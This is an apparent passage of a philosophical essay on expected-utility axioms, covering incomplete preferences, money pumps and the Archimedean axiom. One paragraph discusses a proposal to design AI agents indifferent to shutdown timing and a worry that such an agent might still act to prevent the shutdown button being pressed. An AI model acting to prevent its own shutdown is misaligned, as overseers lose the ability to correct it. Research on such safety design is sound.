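The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks we *can* compare such careers. On her view, one option can be better than another, worse, equally good, or "on a par" with it. Bales and colleagues describe parity as a kind of rough equality. Parity still conflicts with completeness, because when two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so neither is at least as good as the other. Chang can therefore reject completeness without calling the careers incomparable.

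Both views are about the value of the careers, whereas the axiom is about preferences. *Hard Choices Made Harder* separates parity from ambivalence, a state of mind that need not involve any belief about objective value. Someone who believes two careers are on a par would naturally leave them unranked in their preferences, but that step requires a further assumption about how preferences should follow value.

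John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether Ines prefers law, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Every precise figure in her range would give her a complete ranking. On one common view of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every such figure, so it is true that she ranks one career at least as high as the other, though neither ranking is definitely hers. Her preferences therefore satisfy completeness, and the small-improvement argument fails because no figure makes both step 1 and step 3 true. If the figure is anything but $25,000, she prefers one of the original careers, contrary to step 1. If it is exactly $25,000, the careers tie and she prefers L⁺ to M, contrary to step 3.

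Broome also argues that if "better than" is vague, no two options are definitely incomparable. Suppose we gradually raise the lawyer's salary from a level at which music is plainly the better career to one at which law is. If the careers were definitely incomparable somewhere in between, we would expect a vague boundary where it is false that music is better but indeterminate whether law is. Broome holds that whenever it is false that music is better and not false that law is better, law is better. That principle would rule out such a boundary, but his critics dispute it.

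The difference between a gap and vagueness also matters for other axioms. Gustafsson (2016) argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, and works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

The remaining explanation is that one figure, perhaps $27,300, correctly describes how Ines values fulfilment, but she doesn't know which. This is compatible with completeness, since she does have a ranking. Ignorance is a plausible explanation when more information about the two careers would settle the matter, or when she hasn't thought about it properly. It is less plausible for the man with two parents in danger, who knows both of them well. If he compared them as carefully as anyone could and still couldn't rank them, it is hard to say what his hidden ranking would consist in.

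### Choosing without a ranking

We can't tell from a single choice whether Ines prefers law to music, is indifferent between them, or leaves them unranked. If she chooses law, a defender of completeness may say she has shown that she ranks it at least as high as music. But she might also have chosen law because she had to choose something.

We can learn more from repeated choices. Suppose Nora chooses the mountains over a coast week with breakfast, and on another day chooses the plain coast week over the mountains. If each choice reveals a weak preference, she ranks the plain coast week at least as high as the mountains, and the mountains at least as high as the coast week with breakfast. By transitivity, she ranks the plain coast week at least as high as the one with breakfast. But whenever she chooses between those two, she takes the one with breakfast. No complete and transitive ranking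 fits all three choices.

A gap explains Nora's choices, but so might a mistake or a change of mind between the two days, like that of the academic who meets her student in a different place each day. The test also misses someone who has a gap but always chooses the coast, because she never makes the revealing choices. We could instead see whether she pays to put off choosing, which an indifferent person has no reason to do. In an experiment that Danan and Ziegelmeyer reported in 2006, people postponed choices even when this was costly, and the experimenters took it as a sign of indecisiveness. People may also postpone a choice because they hope to learn something first.

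So having to choose does not make Nora's preferences complete. When they don't settle the matter, she needs some other way of choosing, such as tossing a coin or taking whatever comes first in the brochure.

### Does completeness ask too much of a finite mind?

Bales and colleagues also argue against completeness on the grounds that our minds are limited. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, but a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime. If rationality required a coherent ranking of every pair of outcomes, it would require something no person can do. They don't expect this argument to persuade defenders of orthodox decision theory.

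Gustafsson replies that preferences are dispositions, like a pocket calculator's ability to add. This deals with the problem of storage. It can also help with coherence, because any ranking that comes from a single utility function satisfies the axioms.

But the reply shows only that a finite agent *could* have complete preferences. If Ines compares the two careers and her procedure produces no ranking, she lacks the disposition to rank them. A calculator that shows an error message when someone divides by zero isn't faulty, because division by zero has no answer. To show that Ines is at fault, we would need an argument that the comparison between her two careers does have one.

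### A dollar in one of two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes gaps that survive "mild sweetening" and asks how to choose when they do. In a version with Nora, a fair coin determines which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for the coast and which holds one for the mountains. The organiser then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. Nora knows all this but cannot see the vouchers, and she may take one box.

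| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | coast and $1 | mountains and $1 |
| Left | mountains | coast |

Suppose a fair coin toss decided which of two boxes holds a trip to the coast and which holds a trip to the mountains, and a dollar was then added to the right box. Nora must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed. She likes money, but she doesn't rank either trip above the other, and adding a dollar to one doesn't make her prefer it. So however the coin landed, she does not prefer the contents of the right box to those of the left. Is she still rationally required to take the right box, since it gives her the same chance of each trip as the left box, plus a dollar?

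It seems she should take the right box, because she knows of a reason to take it, namely the dollar, and of no reason to take the left one. The right box also gives her the same chance of each holiday as the left one, plus the dollar. Hare compares this with a simpler game in which a single box holds one of the two vouchers, and the player can take it with or without the dollar. Leaving the dollar would clearly be a mistake in that game. The chances are the same in both games, so if only the chances matter, leaving the dollar is a mistake in both.

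Hare's theory of *prospectism* supports this answer. It permits an option if and only if the option has the highest expected utility on some way of filling in the agent's missing preferences coherently. Whatever utility function u we use to fill in Nora's, the right box has the higher expected utility, by

0.5[u(coast and $1) − u(coast)] + 0.5[u(mountains and $1) − u(mountains)],

which is above zero because she always prefers to have the dollar.

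There is also a case for letting Nora take either box. She knows that if she could look inside, she would have no preference between them, whatever she saw, so arguably she need not act as if she preferred one. Hare develops this thought into a rival theory, *deferentialism*, though he leans towards prospectism.

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an act if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. It permits Nora to take either box. They reply that the dollar is a reason to take the right box only if other things are equal, and that Nora knows they aren't, because she would also be getting a different holiday.

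In one example, a charity offers a man who has lost everything in a fire a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual-clothes shop. A coin toss determines which of two boxes holds which voucher. The charity then adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit-shop voucher, suit and $1 | casual voucher and $1 |
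| Left | casual voucher and suit | suit-shop voucher |

He would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to any other result, so he should take the left box. Yet if he counts the items separately, the right box seems better, because both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar. This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item. It doesn't affect the argument from equal chances, because only the left box gives him a chance of the combination he wants.

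Another objection from Bales and colleagues does concern chances. Suppose the roll of a die puts the coast voucher in the right box with probability 1/6 and the mountains voucher there otherwise, with the other voucher going in the left box. In the one-box game, the dollar decides the choice whatever the odds. In the two-box game with the die, prospectism permits either box, because the right box now probably contains the mountains and the left one the coast. Bales and colleagues find it surprising that the dollar decides the two-box game only when the chances are equal. But a defender of prospectism can explain this. When the boxes offer different chances of the two holidays, the choice depends again on how Nora compares the holidays. She ranks neither above the other, and a dollar is too little to change that.

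### Should she defer to her better-informed self?

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that Nora must take the right box if her gaps are rational. They first criticise the idea that she may adopt whatever attitude she would have if she could see inside. Suppose one ticket gives her the coast plus a dollar on heads and just the coast on tails, and another does the reverse. She should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though she won't be once she knows how the coin landed. So knowing that she will lack an attitude later doesn't always entitle her to lack it now.

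They also consider what makes the options attractive to her. The coast offers swimming, and the mountains offer quiet. The right box gives her more swimming and less quiet than the left if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails, so these considerations balance out. The dollar is a reason to choose the right box, and nothing offsets it.

A defender of the left box might deny that the considerations balance, because the claim that they do seems to assume that swapping the two holidays between heads and tails makes no difference. Francis and Gustafsson argue for this assumption. Suppose a wheel is equally likely to stop on red, blue or green, and Nora could now also get a week in a leaking tent, which is worse than both holidays in every way she cares about.

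| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | coast | mountains | tent |
| T₂ | tent | mountains | coast |
| T₃ | mountains | tent | coast |
| T₄ | mountains | coast | tent |

T₂ is T₁ with the coast and the tent swapped between two equally likely colours. The coast is better than the tent in every way, so there is no hard comparison here, and Nora should not care which colour brings the coast. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore the unchanged third colour, so she should be indifferent between T₁ and T₂. The same goes for T₂ and T₃, where the mountains and the tent swap places, and for T₃ and T₄, where the tent and the coast do. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between T₁ and T₄. Both give the tent on green, so she can ignore green and should also be indifferent to swapping the coast and the mountains between red and blue.

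The left box is then as good as a box with the coast on heads and the mountains on tails. However the coin lands, the right box gives her the same holiday as that box would, plus a dollar. So she must prefer the right box to the left one.

To keep Competitiveness, Bales and colleagues would have to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or Nora's indifference to swaps that involve the tent. Someone who accepts Allais's choices already rejects the sure-thing principle. For everyone else, Nora's indifference is the easiest premise to attack, because accepting it already means accepting that only the chances matter when the comparison is easy. Francis and Gustafsson reply that rejecting it would mean giving up almost all reasoning from equal chances, even in cases without gaps.

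Bales and colleagues are also attracted to a stronger principle, which *requires* an agent to take an act that passes their test if some of the others fail it. This principle has a worse problem. Suppose the wheel offers these tickets:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | coast and $1 | mountains | coast |
| U₂ | coast | coast and $1 | mountains |
| U₃ | mountains | coast | coast and $1 |

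On red, U₁ beats U₂ by a dollar, and on the other colours Nora has a gap between their prizes. In a choice between the two, the principle requires her to take U₁. It likewise requires her to take U₂ over U₃ because of blue, and U₃ over U₁ because of green. Francis and Gustafsson use this cycle to reject a similar principle for preferences. Competitiveness itself avoids the cycle because it only permits choices.

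The answer is simpler in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, because a lottery is the same whichever side of the coin brings which holiday. The right box is an even chance of "coast and $1" or "mountains and $1", and the left box is an even chance of the same holidays without the dollar. By independence, adding the dollar to one holiday improves the lottery, and adding it to the other improves it again, so by transitivity the right box is better than the left. Nora must therefore take the right box, even if she doesn't rank the coast against the mountains.

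## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led to a dominated choice?

Nora may have good reasons for leaving the coast and the mountains unranked, but the gap could still cost her money. Suppose she holds a voucher for a week at the coast (A), and a charge of a few dollars on either holiday would not make her rank it against the other. An exploiter tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

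1. She can swap A for B, a week in the mountains.
2. If she does, she can swap B for A⁻, the week at the coast with a $5 charge.

She has a preferential gap at each offer, so her preferences permit both swaps. If she makes both, she has paid $5 for the voucher she started with. Ruth Chang described a sequence like this in 1997.

This pump is non-forcing because Nora can refuse either swap without going against her preferences, whereas Mr. S. could not refuse the department head's offer without going against his. If she stops at B, the exploiter has only exchanged one holiday for another, so he can't rely on the scheme to make money. But if Nora makes both swaps, she knowingly pays for what she could have kept, so at least one of her choices looks like a mistake.

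### The precaution principle

*Money-Pump Arguments* puts the mistake at the first swap. Gustafsson's derivation has four premises:

- Making both swaps is irrational.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach (decision-tree separability).
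- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Suppose Nora's preferences are rational and she makes both swaps. The first two premises imply that one of the swaps is irrational. At the second offer, she can end up only with B or A⁻, and she prefers neither to the other, so separability implies that taking A⁻ is not irrational. The first swap is therefore irrational. The last premise implies that it is irrational even if she then keeps B and declines the second swap.

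The general result is a precaution principle. An agent that can either take X or move on to a choice between X⁻ and Y should take X unless it prefers Y to X⁻. There is also a less formal argument for this. If Nora gives up A, she can end up with A⁻, which is worse, or with B, which is no better, so she risks a loss with no chance of a gain.

The second premise can be disputed. Rabinowicz suggested a counterexample in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ and A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A⁻, but both rank A above A⁻. Perhaps each swap is then acceptable and only making both is irrational. Gustafsson answers that nobody makes both choices at once. If a rule prohibited the pair but neither swap, Nora could never use it to decide what to do next.

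Gustafsson has changed his mind about the last premise. In 2016, he held that the first swap is irrational only if the agent goes on to take A⁻. He now thinks that view makes the rationality of a choice depend implausibly on future events.

If Nora follows the precaution principle, she refuses the first offer and keeps A, so the simple pump no longer works on her. But Gustafsson uses the same principle to build a pump that does.

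### The Precaution Money Pump

Let A⁻⁻ be the coast with a $10 charge and B⁻ the mountains with a $5 charge. Nora leaves every version of the coast unranked against every version of the mountains. She again starts with A, and the offers stop once she accepts one:

1. She can take A⁻ or go on.
2. She can take A⁻⁻ or go on.
3. She can take B or go on.
4. She can take B⁻ or keep A.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A for free.

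At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she might choose either option. At the third, going on could therefore lead to B⁻, a worse version of B, or to A, which she doesn't prefer to B⁻. By the precaution principle, she takes B. The second offer is then a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, and again she might choose either. At the first offer, going on could lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, or to B, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻⁻. So she takes A⁻ and pays $5 for her own voucher.

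As with the Upfront Money Pump, Nora only needs to trust herself to choose rationally later at points she can reach without a mistake. If she could reach the fourth offer without a mistake, the precaution principle would forbid refusing the third, so she can't. If she could reach the third without a mistake, she would take B there, and the principle would forbid refusing the first, so she can't do that either. If she could reach the second without a mistake, refusing it would have to be a mistake, so she would take A⁻⁻. But then refusing A⁻ at the first offer would cost her another $5. She therefore can't reach the second offer without a mistake, and must take A⁻.

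The pump works only if the gap remains when either holiday carries a charge. Gustafsson assumes that if two options are so hard to compare that a small loss on one side doesn't settle the comparison, some small loss on the other side shouldn't settle it either. This is plausible for Nora. If her gap also remains under larger charges, the exploiter can add earlier rounds and extract a large sum.

Her preferences alone don't force her to pay. She could refuse all four offers, or take B at the third, without ever choosing an option worse than another available to her. She pays because the precaution principle forbids her to rely on choosing well later. An objector can say that she fully controls whether the bad result happens, so she should go on and then avoid it.

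### Remembering what one has turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that would let her do this. An agent following it never chooses an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, Nora will not take A⁻ once she has given up A. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy rules out B⁻ at the fourth offer because the agent has turned down B, so she would keep A. It also rules out A⁻⁻ at the second offer because she has turned down A⁻. With both of the bad results that worried her ruled out, refusing the first offer can lead only to A or B.

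The policy alone allows her to take A⁻ at the first offer, since she has not yet turned anything down. But she can now see that if she refuses it, she may end up with something better than A⁻ and cannot end up with anything worse. Gustafsson's book also contains a broader precaution principle, which forbids an option if it could turn out worse than the alternative and the alternative could not turn out worse than it. Given the policy, this principle requires her to refuse A⁻, which would save her the $5.

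A policy like this would be little help if it sometimes required Nora to choose against her preferences, as resolute choice required Mr. S to do. Thornley proves that the policy never requires this of an agent that knows all the offers, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences.

Suppose Nora turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could require her to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y when she preferred Y to Z. It rules out Y only if she prefers X to Y, and then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X. She would have foreseen this and taken X, so she would not be facing this choice. The same reasoning applies to larger decision trees.

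The proof assumes that Nora can foresee which options she will have. If an unexpected storm closes the mountain road after she has given up A, every remaining option may be worse than A. Her policy would then rule out all of them, and she would have to suspend it. This is not an objection to her incomplete preferences, because someone with complete preferences could have the same bad luck.

### Is the lost option a sunk cost?

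*Money-Pump Arguments* rejected the idea behind Thornley's reply a year before the reply appeared. At the second offer of the simple pump, Nora can no longer have A. Gustafsson regards A as a sunk cost, which gives her no reason to choose B over A⁻. He considers an agent who reasons that it must keep B now because its first swap was rational only if it was going to keep B. In his view, such an agent hasn't explained why the rationality of a past choice should matter to it. Machina's comparison with a meal already eaten doesn't help either. It shows that an option's value can depend on what the agent did earlier, but Nora's policy is based on an option she didn't choose.

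People usually commit the sunk-cost fallacy by choosing something worse. For example, someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, although she would rather go home. Nora's policy never leads her to choose something she likes less. She considers the past only when her preferences leave a choice open. If she may settle such a choice by tossing a coin, she may surely settle it by remembering what she turned down.

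Gustafsson can accept this and still defend the precaution principle. He needs to claim only that it would not be irrational for Nora to break her policy and take A⁻. This and his other premises imply that the first swap is irrational even if she is certain that she will keep B. He notes that he derives this without assuming anything about what she expects to do.

But that makes the conclusion harder to accept. If Nora knows she will stop at B, she swaps one holiday for another that she ranks no lower, at no charge, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. If she then unexpectedly took A⁻, it would be more natural to blame the second swap, which cost her $5. This requires giving up separability, but only where the agent's preferences leave a choice open. McClennen's defence of Mr. S. requires much more, because Mr. S. must turn down something he prefers.

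The money-pump argument is therefore weaker against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. An agent with cyclic preferences has to choose against them to escape the pump, while an agent with incomplete preferences can escape by choosing options its preferences already permit.

### Comparing whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this kind of policy into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent keeps only the acceptable plans among those still open to it, which rules out any plan to which it prefers another. If several remain, it may follow any of them that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

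When the Precaution Money Pump begins, Nora's plans can get her A, A⁻, A⁻⁻, B or B⁻. Only A and B are acceptable, so the rule, unlike Thornley's policy alone, excludes A⁻ at the first offer. If she reaches the fourth offer, A and B⁻ are both acceptable by her current preferences, but she keeps A because the plan leading to B⁻ was worse than the plan leading to B that she had earlier.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit this. When all results are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Being opportunistic requires foresight and the new rule. With both, the agent can reach exactly those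 results it would have accepted if offered all the options at once.

The result extends to trees with chance events. If the agent picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this condition if the agent uses backward induction, but backward induction gives no clear prediction when a later choice is between unranked options. Petersen handles this with a method that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995, in which the agent solves the whole problem once for each way it might make the later choice and then compares the solutions. This method does not guarantee that the agent avoids dominated choices if it considers only its current preferences, but it does if the agent also follows the rule and considers its earlier plans.

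These theorems show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated choices. They do not show that it is rational for an agent to let options it no longer has affect its choices, so anyone persuaded by the sunk-cost objection will also object to this part of Petersen's rule.

### Could an agent gain by filling its gaps?

An agent might avoid dominated choices only by behaving as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth once argued that an agent could safely refuse both to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom and to trade mushroom for anchovy. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdraws this claim. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a dominated strategy, because it could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to more complete preferences.

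For example, Nora's two utility functions value the coast at (3, 1), the mountains at (1, 3) and a week at a lake at (1.5, 1.5). Suppose she holds a voucher for the lake, and a coin toss will decide whether she is offered the coast or the mountains in exchange. If she refuses every swap between unranked holidays, she is sure to keep the lake. If she commits to accepting whichever swap comes up, she has an even chance of the coast or the mountains. This is worth (2, 2), so before the toss she prefers it to keeping the lake. Once committed, she acts as if she preferred both the coast and the mountains to the lake.

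(Someone who accepts Lederman's Negative Dominance would deny that she should prefer the toss to the lake.)

Petersen replies that the argument assumes an agent that chooses badly. Wentworth and Lorell's agent considers each trade separately and refuses whenever it has no preference. An agent that compares whole plans would reject the plan of refusing both swaps, even though its preferences remain incomplete. It can also plan to accept only the coast swap, worth (2.25, 1.25), or only the mountain swap, worth (1.25, 2.25), and it has no preference between either of these plans and accepting both.

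But Nora then has to follow the plan she chose. If she waits for the toss and accepts the swap on a whim half the time, her prospects are worth (1.75, 1.75), which is worse on both functions than accepting every time. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because she has not turned down anything better than the lake. To avoid it, she needs to let her earlier plan settle a choice even though she now has no preference between the options.

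The same problem arises over a series of choices. Earlier, Nora revealed the gap in her preferences by choosing the mountains over the coast with breakfast and, on another day, the coast without breakfast over the mountains. If these choices are for holidays in two successive years and she cares only about their total value, she gets one week in each place, worth (4, 4). The opposite choices would have given her the same two weeks plus a breakfast, worth (4.1, 4.1), so the choices that revealed the gap were dominated.

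If she had known about both years in advance, a rule for comparing whole plans would have prevented this. If she takes the mountains in the first year without knowing about the second, a rule that takes lost options into account will require her to take the mountains again, because choosing the coast would leave her with less than she could have had. Her arbitrary choice in the first year then determines her choice in the second, which would otherwise have been open.

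### How much of the gap remains?

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the process by which repeated choices reduce an agent's permissible options until it acts as if its preferences were complete. In the standard case, where the agent knows what it may face, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur. Suppose a mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and starts walking towards the hay. We can now predict what it will eat, but it could just as well have gone to the water, so its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay.

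In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen replies with two menus. From A, A⁺ and B, an agent with a preferential gap may choose B, and if it faces the same menu again, it may choose A⁺, so it strictly prefers neither B nor A⁺ to the other. It isn't indifferent between them either, because it may choose A⁺ from a menu of A⁺, B and B⁺, whereas an indifferent agent would always choose B⁺. No complete and transitive ranking therefore fits its possible choices from both menus.

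When all outcomes are certain and an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, any option that the agent disprefers to nothing else on the menu is at the top of the menu in some complete ranking that respects those preferences. An observer who sees the agent follow one plan through one decision tree can therefore always explain the result without assuming that its preferences are incomplete. The incompleteness shows only in what the agent might have done instead, or in what it would do in another tree.

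This matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps in designing artificial agents. The agents would have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so they would not spend resources to influence when someone presses the shutdown button. Wentworth worries that such an agent could still choose and carry out a plan that involves pressing the button or preventing others from pressing it. Petersen agrees that gaps alone don't prevent this but says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

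Another participant raises a related case. The agent chooses between A and B, and if it takes B, it can later trade B for A⁺. Although it has a gap between A and B, it must take B first, because choosing A would mean forgoing A⁺. An agent can therefore have a gap between two states and still use one of them to reach something better. Petersen answers that the agent may still end up with either A⁺ or B, so the gap between those outcomes remains.

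Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for agents that encounter options they had not foreseen. Suppose all options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then, however many choices the agent faces, its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if an agent could compare any two coast holidays and any two mountain holidays, but no coast holiday with any mountain holiday, it could still choose either the best coast holiday or the best mountain holiday.

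Few realistic preference gaps meet this condition. Nora prefers both the coast and the mountains to staying home, so she can compare home with each. If home belonged to a class, both holidays would have to belong to it too, and she would have to be able to rank them, which she can't do. The limit therefore doesn't apply to her full set of preferences, and it doesn't establish how far a long series of surprises could narrow her choices.

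### Which other arguments need completeness?

*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes completeness in arguing for the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, the case for transitivity and independence therefore shrinks too, but much of it remains:

| Preferences that the argument is meant to rule out | Does it need completeness? |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and longer strict cycles | no |
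| Cycles that contain ties and at least one strict preference | no |
| A ≻ B ≻ C, with A and C unranked | yes |
| A ≻ B, but the mixture with B preferred to the mixture with A | no |
| A ≻ B, but the two mixtures tied or unranked | yes |

The arguments that don't need completeness start from strict preferences or derive them from dominance, so these preferences determine the agent's choice at every step that matters. The arguments against cycles with ties use Gustafsson's wheel and three tickets. Together, the arguments about cycles support Suzumura consistency. Bradley (2015) holds in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and that Suzumura consistency is then enough instead of transitivity.

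Suppose Nora prefers hotel A to hotel B for its beach, and B to hotel C for its food, but finds A and C too different to compare. Her preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. She holds A, and an exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is A minus a charge. If she considers each offer separately, her preferences permit the first swap and require the other two, assuming the charge is small enough that she still prefers A⁻ to B. She would then finish with A⁻ instead of A.

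But she does not have to make the first swap, and if she looks ahead, she can keep A. If the exploiter leaves out the last offer, she will foresee that giving up A leads to B, which she ranks below A, and will refuse for that reason alone. The wheel does not produce a cycle here either, since dominance does not rank two options when she has a preferential gap between them.

The chain causes a difficulty for Thornley's policy. If Nora had turned down A and then had to choose between B and C, the policy would exclude B, because A ≻ B, but not C. She would have to take C although she prefers B to C. This is why his proof assumes transitivity. Petersen's rule avoids the difficulty by excluding both B and C at the start, B because of A and C because of B, and so requires her to take A.

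One argument against the chain uses neither a money pump nor completeness. Suppose one ticket gives A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while another gives B on heads and C on tails. The first ticket is better however the coin lands, so Nora should prefer it. The tickets are the lotteries 0.5A+0.5B and 0.5C+0.5B, which mix A and C with the same third option in the same proportion. If independence works in both directions, preferring the first mixture to the second implies preferring A to C, so A ≻ C. This argument won't persuade someone who doubts independence.

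Money pumps can't establish that strong form of independence for an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose Nora prefers A to B but leaves pA+(1-p)C unranked against pB+(1-p)C. She holds the mixture with A, and an exploiter offers to swap it for the mixture with B. If she accepts and the draw gives her B, he will offer to trade it for A⁻, which is A minus a small charge. She would accept, since she prefers A⁻ to B, so the two trades would leave her with her original lottery, but with A⁻ in place of A. But she can foresee this and refuse the first offer, which her preferences permit. The multi-utility theorem assumes both transitivity and independence for weak preference, so an agent that gives up completeness needs a reason other than money pumps to have even a set of utility functions.

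## Does rationality require the Archimedean axiom?

Vera prefers three pennies to one, and one penny to sudden death. She also refuses every gamble that offers three pennies at some risk of death, however small. These preferences violate the Archimedean axiom, although they can satisfy the other three. The example goes back at least to 1953, when the economist Armen Alchian published a version with candy bars. It is the standard counterexample to the axiom because refusing to risk death for two more pennies sounds sensible.

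### Risks people take every day

The usual answer is that nearly everybody would accept a small enough risk of death for a minor gain. Francis, in *Summary*, points out that a car might kill you on your way to the shops, but that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper to avoid that risk. Someone who crosses a quiet road to pick up a coin also accepts some risk of death for a few pence. If Vera does such things, she doesn't have the preference she claims to have. Perhaps she imagines a risk of one in a hundred when she hears the question, because nobody has an intuitive sense of one in a trillion.

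The shopping trip is an imperfect example, because even a person who cared only about survival would need food. But she wouldn't cross town for nicer bread, and most of us would. The reply therefore works as a claim about what most people prefer, but it gives no reason to call someone irrational if she really does refuse all such risks.

Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that nobody can reject the axiom only in extreme cases, such as risking death for a penny. Suppose ten steps lead from losing a penny to dying, and each harm is somewhat worse than the one before. Suppose Vera would always accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of the next harm rather than suffer the present one for certain. By independence, she can replace each harm in a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the next, and by transitivity she ends up accepting a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of death to keep her penny. To refuse this, she must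 give up transitivity or independence, or hold that at some step no chance of the next harm is small enough to accept.

Vera could say that the last step is special because death differs in kind from any injury. But then she would rather suffer the worst injury for certain than accept any additional risk of death, however small. Patients accept a small risk of dying under anaesthetic to have a painful knee repaired, and few of us think them irrational.

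### Why there is no ordinary money pump

Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C. *Money-Pump Arguments* separates the ways an agent's preferences over these three can violate the axiom. Completeness rules out violations in which some mixture of A and C has a preferential gap with B. Transitivity and independence rule out violations in which some mixture ties with B, because a mixture with a slightly higher chance of A would then be better than B and one with a slightly lower chance would be worse, as the axiom requires. That leaves agents who prefer every mixture to B, however small the chance of A, and agents like Vera, who prefer B to every mixture, however small the chance of C.

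Gustafsson gives an example of an agent who violates the Archimedean axiom but whom no money pump can force into a sure loss. The agent follows a rule called Stochastic Leximin: it compares two lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome and prefers the one with the lower chance. If these chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. (The wording in Gustafsson's book accidentally reverses the comparison.) The agent's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, which are completeness, transitivity and independence.

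We can see why by working backward through a finite series of offers. At the last choice, the agent takes the option it likes best. If independence holds for ties as well as strict preferences, improving one branch of a lottery always improves the whole lottery. The agent therefore ends up with a plan it ranks at least as high as any other, including refusing every offer. It never pays for what it could have kept, because that is worse than refusing every offer. This reasoning doesn't use the Archimedean axiom.

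### Paying for almost nothing

Gustafsson offers two substitutes for a money pump. The Lexi-Optimist Pump is for agents who accept any chance of A, however small. Leo, for example, prefers any chance of reconciling with his estranged brother (A), with a week at home (C) otherwise, to a certain week at the coast (B). He also prefers the coast to home by enough that he would still choose it if staying at home came with $5. By transitivity, he prefers any chance of a reconciliation, with a week at home otherwise, to a certain week at home with $5.

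An exploiter can therefore sell Leo a one-in-a-billion chance of a reconciliation for $5, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance at the same price. Leo will almost certainly lose his $5 and spend the week at home.

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to agents like Vera. She holds a ticket that gives her three pennies with probability q and otherwise kills her. The exploiter offers to swap it for two pennies for certain. She prefers two pennies to one, and one penny to any gamble that could kill her, so she accepts however close q is to 1. When q is very close to 1, she gives up a penny to avoid a death that would almost certainly not have happened.

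These losses are only nearly certain, since Leo might get his reconciliation and Vera's penny might save her life. Gustafsson therefore needs another principle, which he calls Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent who knows what offers it faces does not give up a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to end up with just what it would have had by walking away, minus that amount. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the principle that a rational agent doesn't pay for what it could keep for free, so he calls the result "almost a money-pump argument".

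Vera's trade doesn't look foolish at ordinary odds. Someone who satisfies the axiom could pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death and proportionally less for smaller risks, so she would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. Vera differs only in that she would still pay the penny when the risk is one in a trillion or less. Likewise, for any particular ticket Leo buys, there is an ordinary utility function on which it is worth $5. No single trade is the mistake, so the principle has to rule out the whole pattern of trades Leo and Vera would make as the odds shrink.

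The principle also comes close to assuming the axiom it is meant to prove. Leo prefers a week at home with $5 to a week at home without it, but he prefers every mixture of a reconciliation and a week at home to both, however small the chance of reconciliation. These preferences already violate the Archimedean axiom, and the middle option is the worst one plus $5. Limit Unexploitability forbids Leo to act on preferences of this form. Gustafsson can reply that the axiom is most convincing in such cases and that his argument extends it to the rest. But a reader who thinks a reconciliation is worth any sum has no reason to accept the principle even when the sum is $5.

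Gustafsson says that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour. He finds his argument compelling for agents that have no such differences, or at least none that rationality allows. This is a large concession because, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes in presenting Hausner's theorem, an agent that satisfies the other axioms but has no ordinary utility function must have lexicographic preferences. An agent that satisfies the other axioms and has no infinite differences would therefore already satisfy the Archimedean axiom.

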